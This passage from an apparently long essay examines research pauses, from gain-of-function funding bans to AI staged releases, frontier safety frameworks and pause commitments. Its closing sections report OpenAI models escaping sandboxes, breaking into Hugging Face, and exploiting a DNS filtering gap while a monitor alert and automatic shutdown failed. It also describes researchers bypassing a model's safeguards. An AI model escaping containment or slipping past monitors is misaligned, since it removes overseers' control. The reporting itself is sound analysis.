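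### A ban and an unfinished rulebook

The 2024 policy merged the separate American rules, broadened them, and ended an exemption for surveillance and vaccine work. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the research that needs review. But the policy also dropped the requirement that an enhanced pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein finds this hard to explain, and argues that without the requirement, scientists can justify almost any risk by saying the knowledge might someday be useful.

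The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed that deadline. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

Under the new policy, the United States Government (2026) refuses to fund work with a biological agent if the work seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, or has "a substantial risk" of achieving one, and serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct agent, and the harm can include dangerous information. The policy might well have covered the horsepox work if the government had been funding it. Research that only might lead to one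 of the outcomes needs approval from a new independent board.

The new policy replaces "reasonably anticipated" with "has the potential", but defines it in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used for the old phrase, so the difficulty remains. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thinks officials could apply the new policy either too loosely or too strictly, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese site 虎嗅网.

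The penalties are much clearer. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from further life-science funding for up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern. The 2012 moratorium had no comparable penalties or audits. But researchers also risk losing their funding if they fail to recognise an unexpected danger, which gives them a reason to avoid whole subjects whose boundaries are unclear.

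Publication remains mostly a matter of choice. Journals "could consider" reviewing worrying manuscripts more strictly. The ban generally doesn't cover purely computational work, including the development of biological models and software.

The policy was still not fully in place in late 2026. The government had until 18 October to create the review board. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy allows them 180 days instead of 120. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes, with entries up to 16 November, still showed the projects as paused and included no such requirements. By then the pause, which began in May 2025, had lasted 18 months.

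### Harmful or hollow?

Scientists who oppose the pauses argue that pausing stops work that protects people. In 2012 a majority of the NSABB thought that knowing the mutations could improve bird flu surveillance and vaccine choice, and that secrecy would damage cooperation with countries where the virus circulated. The American Society for Microbiology says that shutting down such broad categories of research, as the 2026 policy does, will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

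The projects halted in 2025 give this complaint some support. 虎嗅网 counts 40 of them, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Others were on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The list of projects cannot establish that motive, but it does suggest that the policy filters projects poorly.

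Other critics think the pauses restrained very little. The signatories of the 2012 moratorium ended it themselves. The 2014 pause exempted nearly half of the projects it had stopped, and the review that followed approved two more. None of the American rules covered privately funded research, and extending them to it would require new legislation or regulations. The NSABB's minority also doubted the promised benefits, since the mutations selected in a laboratory may not be the ones that arise in nature, and surveillance at the time was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

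| Halt | Specified | Recognised | Honoured | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction of the H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | No | Only in finished manuscripts, and then disputed | No, the board reversed its advice | No |
| Researchers' moratorium, 2012–13 | Yes, one kind of H5N1 experiment | After the first two studies | Yes, as far as anyone reported | Gave time to write rules, but both papers appeared |
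| Funding pause, 2014–17 | Partly, since it relied on a forecast | By the funder, project by project | Yes, with ten exceptions | Only for federally funded work |
| Horsepox paper, 2018 | No common line | Journals disagreed | No | No |
| Funding halt from May 2025 | Broadly, in disputed terms | Probably too often | Yes, up to mid-November 2026 | Too early to tell |

Both complaints can be true. A rule that depends on a vague forecast can stop an antibody study in one laboratory and miss a dangerous virus in another, and a rule tied to federal funding doesn't cover a privately funded team. The pauses that held did so because the 2012 signatories had little to lose by waiting, or because an agency controlled the funding. Neither condition helped in the two disputes over publication, where the researchers already had their results and eventually found a journal willing to print them.

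## What did staged releases of AI models achieve?

AI developers can release models on their own websites, whereas virologists with a disputed result still had to find a journal to publish it. Unless a government steps in, any delay in releasing a model is therefore the developer's choice. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with openness in its name, but its founders expected almost from the start that it would eventually withhold some of its work.

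On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of those founders, emailed another, Elon Musk, about an essay on "hard takeoff", a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable very quickly. Sutskever reasoned that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that "as we get closer to building AI, it will make sense to start being ...", but he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being. Internal Tech Emails, an online archive, reproduces the message.

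OpenAI made a similar public statement in its 2018 Charter. It was publishing most of its research at the time but expected to publish less later because of "safety and security concerns".

Both statements are predictions about OpenAI's behaviour, and neither contains a danger threshold. It is hard to think of anything OpenAI could have done to break them. It could have published everything for another ten years and said that the concerns were not yet serious enough, or stopped the next morning to protect a product, which outsiders could not have distinguished from caution. The email was also private, so it put nobody's reputation at stake. OpenAI later defended staying closed by publishing the passage in a dispute with Musk, to show he had understood that its mission did not require it to give away its most advanced AI.

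### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI first held back a model on these grounds in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four sizes, measured by number of weights, or parameters. It published the smallest and withheld the rest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, lists ways people might misuse the larger models: writing fake news, impersonating others in email, or filling social media with automated abuse. Larger models generally wrote better, so OpenAI planned to learn from each size before releasing the next.

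| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | None |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

Between releases, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It sorted possible abusers into three tiers, from curious amateurs to state-backed groups. Four outside institutions studied the larger models under legal agreements or through a secure interface. Cornell University examined how readily people believed the models' text, the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon looked at their biases, and the University of Texas at Austin looked at whether software could detect their text. In May OpenAI also published samples from all four models, including the two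 it was still withholding, so that others could build detectors.

Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse on public forums. These people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have produced some of the interest in misuse that the company was monitoring. The researchers also conceded that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals well. By November they reported "minimal evidence of misuse".

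The credibility scores come from Cornell's surveys, in which people rated news stories that GPT-2 had written. OpenAI said the results made it "more inclined" to release the largest model, because that model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version. This is a marginal-risk argument, and the baseline was a model that OpenAI itself had published three months earlier. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than that baseline, but 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, the largest version available to the public until August. A developer that judges each staged release against the previous one raises its own baseline with every release.

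The surveys were also weak evidence for such a small difference. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers ran a survey on a different date for each model size, and the first had 125 people per version of the story. The gap of 0.19 might partly reflect differences between the groups of people who answered. The first survey took place on 24 July, too late to inform the release in May.

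OpenAI never said what score, or how much misuse, would have stopped it from releasing the full model. It came closest in August, when it wrote that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model "could change this". The Middlebury researchers then found that people could fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse. OpenAI listed this among its findings on the day it released the full model.

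By then others had shown that they could build such a model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and meant to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it was possible. As in the unilateralist's curse, one party's restraint did not prevent a release, because the other went ahead. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since OpenAI had already described the method and motivated people could repeat it.

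### False alarm or rehearsal

In 2019, some researchers thought delaying GPT-2 was a wise precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Gary Marcus still considers it a stunt in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He notes that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic, and he accuses them of repeating the same "Scare, hype, release" routine ever since.

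Marcus has a point about incentives. A signal of sincerity is supposed to involve some sacrifice, and a developer that withholds a model does lose some users. But calling a model too dangerous to publish also advertises it. If the attention is worth more than the lost users, a company with no concern about the danger would withhold the model too, so outsiders learn little from the decision.

OpenAI presented the staged release of GPT-2 as a test case for developers of more powerful models. On this reading, it mattered little whether GPT-2 was dangerous, because a weak model is good for practice. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Some other developers also limited their releases in 2019. The makers of Grover, a model that generated fake news for research, released it in stages,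 and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. However, these examples come from OpenAI's own report, and they do not show that GPT-2's release made other developers more cautious.

The alarm seems to have been false in the short run. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November that threats from less skilled abusers were "not as immediate as we previously thought", because getting consistently convincing text out of the model still took a lot of human supervision. Learning that was worth a nine-month delay. But OpenAI never practised the hardest part, which is deciding against a release. It had not stated any result that would have ended the sequence early, and it made the decisions itself even though it wanted to publish.

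Outside testers who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they report something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a partial remedy, in which a neutral board would choose who gets early access.

### When the boundary leaks

A release stage limited to certain people works only as long as none of them shares the model. In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that barred commercial use. Within days someone had posted the weights online, ending the research stage before anyone could learn much from it.

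Stability AI had an earlier leak with Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the company first offered a hosted version and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. That leak sped up a planned release, whereas Meta's turned a restricted release into a public one that the company had not planned.

Even with careful vetting, sharing a model's weights with many researchers can carry a high risk of a leak. Suppose a developer sends weights to 200 researchers, each with a 1% chance of leaking them, through carelessness or on principle. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The developer can lower the risk by choosing fewer recipients, but then it learns less from them. It can also keep the weights and let researchers use the model on its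 own machines, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-2's partners.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic chose hosted access for its Mythos models in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for defensive security work.

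The stated reason for limiting Mythos Preview's release was its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though it failed a simulation of industrial control systems.

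Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, objects that none of this was new. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 such flaws, and Mythos scored 83.1% on a standard test, compared with 66.6% for Opus. Newport is right that AI could already find bugs, but the larger change was in turning them into working attacks. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so reliably and could exploit four distinct bugs. Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, found the risk credible and the delay reasonable.

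Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its formal capability thresholds, did not require the restriction. An outsider could not have predicted the restriction from the policy's text. Anthropic said that before releasing the model more widely, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, but it set no standard for how well those safeguards had to work.

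| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations gain Mythos Preview | Defenders need a head start |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more | More critical infrastructure needs protection |
| 9 June | The public gains Fable 5; existing partners gain Mythos 5 | New safeguards are strong enough |
| 12 June | Everyone loses both | An American export-control order |
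| 26 June | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5 | Government approval |
| 1 July | The public regains Fable 5 | The government has lifted the order |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lifts the hacking safeguards for vetted users.

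The safeguards therefore triggered the general release, but the timing is odd. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it needed highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". Seven days later, it described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". It had evidence for this, because outsiders paid to look for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, had found none in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Work on this scale must have been well advanced by 2 June, so the earlier statement was probably out of date or too strong when Anthropic published it, and anyone who relied on it would have expected a longer wait.

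Commercial pressure may have helped, since Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But Anthropic also charged for restricted access. Once partners had used up free credits worth up to $100 million, they paid about three times as much per word for Mythos Preview as the latest Mythos model costs now. A developer loses less revenue by withholding a dangerous model from everyone else if it can sell the model to a few vetted customers.

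### Three days, then a recall

The government order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off all customers to comply, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also produce the exploit. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models.

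It is doubtful that the order was justified on this evidence, most of which comes from the company it constrained. The episode shows how far a hosted release can be undone. Anthropic withdrew a model from the public three days after launch, returned the less restricted version to selected organisations first, and changed the safeguards for everyone at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

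Access to Mythos leaked too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. They could only send requests to Anthropic's machines, and the company could cut them off once it knew, whereas anyone who downloaded LLaMA had the model itself.

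Anthropic has kept the two-track arrangement. In October it opened three levels of access that security teams can apply for. In November it limited *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations and released the same underlying model to the public with safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

### The last stage of an open release

The developer of a hosted model decides who may use it and which requests it will answer, and can later change either decision. Publishing a model's weights permanently gives up that control. If serious misuse of the full GPT-2 had appeared in December 2019, OpenAI could have done little beyond warning people. The same was true of each smaller size from the day of its release. Staging by size let OpenAI withhold only the models it had not yet released, and it assumed that danger grows gradually with size, since experience with smaller models gives no warning of an ability that appears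 only in the largest.

A developer that intends to publish weights can host the model first to learn whether it is dangerous. In the earlier example of quasi-option value, publishing at once was worth 20 on average and waiting for a perfect test was worth 72. Suppose a hosted trial causes the same delay but exposes only 60% of dangerous models. With the same 20% chance of danger, the developer publishes in 88% of cases, including 8% in which the model is dangerous. Publication after the delay brings benefits of 90 and a dangerous model does harm of 400, so the expected value is 0.88 × 90 − 0.08 × 400, or about 47. On these invented numbers, a trial is better than publishing at once if it exposes more than about one in six dangerous models.

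But a hosted trial can easily fall short even of that if all the testers use the model with its filters on. Unless some of them fine-tune it as an attacker would, a clean result is weak evidence that the release that follows will be safe. OpenAI faced this question again in 2025, when it published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2.

### GPT-2 and Mythos on the four tests

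| Test | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | No, OpenAI named its fears but no stopping point | No, Anthropic asked for strong safeguards but set no standard |
| Recognised | OpenAI suspected danger before release | Yes, in tests before release |
| Honoured | OpenAI delayed, then published everything | Anthropic withheld general access until it judged its safeguards ready |
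| Effective | Doubtful, since students published a similar model first | Partly, since defenders got nine weeks' head start |

Mythos does better on the recognition test because Anthropic had flaws it could show to the people responsible for fixing them, whereas OpenAI in 2019 could only guess how people might use fluent text. The two cases are more alike on the other tests, because each company decided for itself when its condition for release had been met and was free to decide early.

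The nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5 gave defenders time to find flaws. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic reported at the same time that finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty, and that defenders now lacked enough capacity to verify, disclose and patch them. Many of the repairs were therefore probably unfinished when Fable 5 was released to the public.

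## Have AI companies kept their promises to pause at a threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The policy's formal thresholds covered other dangers, such as biological weapons. For years Anthropic had made a firmer promise about those thresholds, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI and others adopted similar policies, and since 2025 some of their models have come close enough to the thresholds to test those promises.

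Frontier safety frameworks require a company to add specified safeguards before going further if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, and to stop if it can't add them in time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. Another shared feature is a plan to update the policy periodically, so a company about to reach its stopping point can often revise the policy instead of stopping.

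The if-then rule made agreement easier, since a company that expects dangerous models in ten years and one that expects them in two can sign the same text. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to such a rule at a summit in Seoul. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, and the agreement contained no penalty for breaking the promise. Before the next summit, in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments".

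In this design, a company halts only as a last resort. If its safeguards are always ready in time, it never has to stop, so the absence of halts doesn't by itself show bad faith.

### Anthropic's pause clause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. A model that could help people make biological weapons would need ASL-3, with stronger protections against misuse and against theft of its weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to define them once it better understood more capable models.

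Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, write that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. But the policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The clause was much broader in the second version, published 13 months later, in October 2024. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In that case, it would also have to press the American government to regulate the danger.

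Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed its own rules in the first year. In the log of changes on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy.
- Some tests omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
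- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy called for, because Anthropic did not know how to predict such a margin with confidence.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right. But it concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months. The missed deadline was trivial, but a deadline is one of the few terms in such a policy that an outsider can check without understanding the model.

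### Safeguards on time, under an edited standard

The if-then rule first took effect at Anthropic in May 2025, when the company launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says that complying with its policy pushed it to build better safeguards. This case is the best evidence that a threshold written in advance can change what a company does.

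On 14 May, shortly before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. ASL-3 security had been meant to stop all insiders from stealing model weights except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but insiders are unusually well placed to steal weights, and stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones.

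Anthropic's own clause would have required it to pause if it could not have met the older wording by launch day. Outsiders cannot tell whether it could have met that wording. Applying the looser terms only from the next model onwards would have avoided this doubt.

### Tests that the models outgrew

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pause commitment. It gave three reasons in its announcement, the first being that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026).

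This happened in biology, for example. A model that fails a quick test of biology knowledge probably can't help anyone make a weapon, so for some years a failing score was a good argument that the risk was low. Anthropic's models now pass most such tests, so that argument no longer works. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model that knows biology may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

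Passing the test becomes weaker evidence of danger as more harmless models pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five is dangerous and that dangerous models pass 99% of the time. If harmless models pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 71%. Once harmless models know enough biology to pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 22%. A failure would still be reassuring, but few models would fail.

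Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a large wet-lab trial, a study in a real biology laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long, the company wrote, that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Even a clear result would therefore have applied to a model that Anthropic had already surpassed. No company can solve this problem by writing a more exact threshold.

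Something similar happened with the old policy's threshold for AI research, which was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the duty to make that case.

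The new threshold is a model that compresses two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had previously used that description for the next threshold up, so it replaced a threshold its models were approaching with a more distant one. The new threshold did not require a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but Anthropic published one, as it had promised to at the launch of Opus 4.5. The public therefore got much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have made compulsory.

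Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't fully explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. In 2025 the company was just as unsure about Opus 4, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, which it says came at a reasonable cost. A company can act on an inconclusive test when doing so does little harm to its business, but if it halts development, it might lose its place among the leading developers.

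### Politics and unreachable safeguards

Anthropic's second reason was political. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act too. By 2026, it wrote, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level. The political mood was much the same that September, when President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

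The third reason was that no company could reach the higher levels of safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research institute, whose highest standard, Security Level 5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND called meeting it "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have written requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5 that were easy enough to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

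That refusal is to its credit. But the third reason describes the situation the pause clause was meant for, in which a company cannot build adequate safeguards before its models need them. Anthropic saw that situation coming and withdrew the promise before it arrived. Its motive may have been entirely sincere, as the theory of time inconsistency would predict.

### What version 3.0 promises

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company unilaterally commits to keep at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security Level 4, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves, is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but nonbinding. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers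 of its models and the state of its safeguards.

Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Changing the starting point can matter even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose two companies would each use an expensive safeguard only if the other did. If both start with it, both keep it, but if both start without it, neither adds it because each is waiting for the other. The old starting point was fragile too, since a third company that never adopted the safeguard could have led the other two to drop it. Anthropic partly makes up for the change by promising a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable.

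Version 3.0 also removed the references to cyber operations, which the old policy had marked for active assessment but had not made a formal category. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. This was the company's most costly publicly known act of restraint, and it concerned a danger that the written policy no longer mentioned.

Anthropic revised its policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This freedom has some value inside the company, but every developer has it even without a policy. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

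### Was the promise broken?

Critics feel misled because many people had understood the pause commitment as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said its biggest change is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, but others say the old commitment was stronger than "implied" suggests. Critics also fear that companies with frameworks modelled on Anthropic's will now weaken them without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

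Anthropic's defenders reply that a promise nobody will keep does harm. Under the old policy, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. Now that this reason is gone, it can describe the danger more frankly. The company also kept every safeguard already in place.

Williams and Freund started out fairly negative and became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the clause and paused when necessary, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and explained why. They prefer the third option. The second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each model added little risk, even when it added a lot. They accept that the first would have meant falling behind other developers, and that the company believes it could then no longer do safety research.

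They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that paused would have sent a credible signal of danger and perhaps moved others to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if the company said in it that the danger was too high and then justified going ahead. They also list some easy promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring board approval for its most capable models.

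They were less worried than others about losing the old clause, partly because they "already thought it was unlikely Anthropic would actually pause". They are sympathetic specialists who knew the policy closely, and they doubted the promise even while it was in force.

On the public evidence, Anthropic did not break its pause commitment. It never announced that it had reached a threshold without the required safeguards, and it withdrew the commitment before that could happen. Version 3.0 is harder to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, because it would let Anthropic report that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and proceed anyway. Anthropic's best defence would be that the Seoul text covers the risk from its own model and that rivals would create most of the danger without it, but every signatory could make this marginal-risk argument.

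### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI also made its commitments depend on what others do. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards that level requires. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

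The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The duty to announce the change is useful because outsiders could not criticise a secret exception. The duty to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is weaker than it looks, since the rival might have almost none. If several companies have such clauses, the most careless developer can lower the standard for all of them, even though each keeps slightly stronger safeguards than the rival it is responding to.

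Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" when it revised its framework. But he was happy overall to see the framework updated and noted that the update wasn't strictly required, Fortune (2025) reported. Other critics objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Removing a danger loosens a framework more than moving a threshold does, because the framework then no longer requires the company to act on any test result for that danger.

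### The first pause of 2026

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models online. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined the workloads one at a time.

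A separate worry was Astra, a model in development that was not involved in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Three days later, the news story reproduced in Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that the company had halted some "internal activities" with a new model over such fears.

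OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, often while using tools. Fortune (2026) described this as a pause in "some aspects" of training, which is fair, since smaller runs continued. But OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that had not yet moved to more secure systems.

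OpenAI named both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The break-in clearly caused the first restrictions, which began immediately after it. The preset threshold separately led OpenAI to apply its strictest security rules to Astra and monitor every use of it with tools, once the company thought the model might be Critical. This is the closest public case to a company stopping work because a model reached a threshold it had set in advance.

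Whether OpenAI fully honoured its framework is debatable. It let some Astra training continue under the new controls, which is consistent with the rule if those controls amounted to the safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI wrote the controls, judged them sufficient and said only that Astra "may" be Critical. It also announced plans to revise the framework, and by November it had released a model called GPT-6 Astra.

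OpenAI reported that the measures greatly burdened and delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. A company interested only in appearances could have chosen less burdensome measures. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

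### The second pause

The new controls failed about a month later. On 20 September OpenAI was training an internal research model to answer questions by searching a stored copy of the web. The model was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS (the system that translates website names into addresses) and used it to reach a public chatbot.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had written that staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was a false alarm. If this alert was one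 of those, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

OpenAI stopped the run, and later in the week it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Condon dates the wider pause to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. In its incident report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the escape of 20 September rather than to those disclosures. The report is better evidence than the timing, at least of OpenAI's stated reason.

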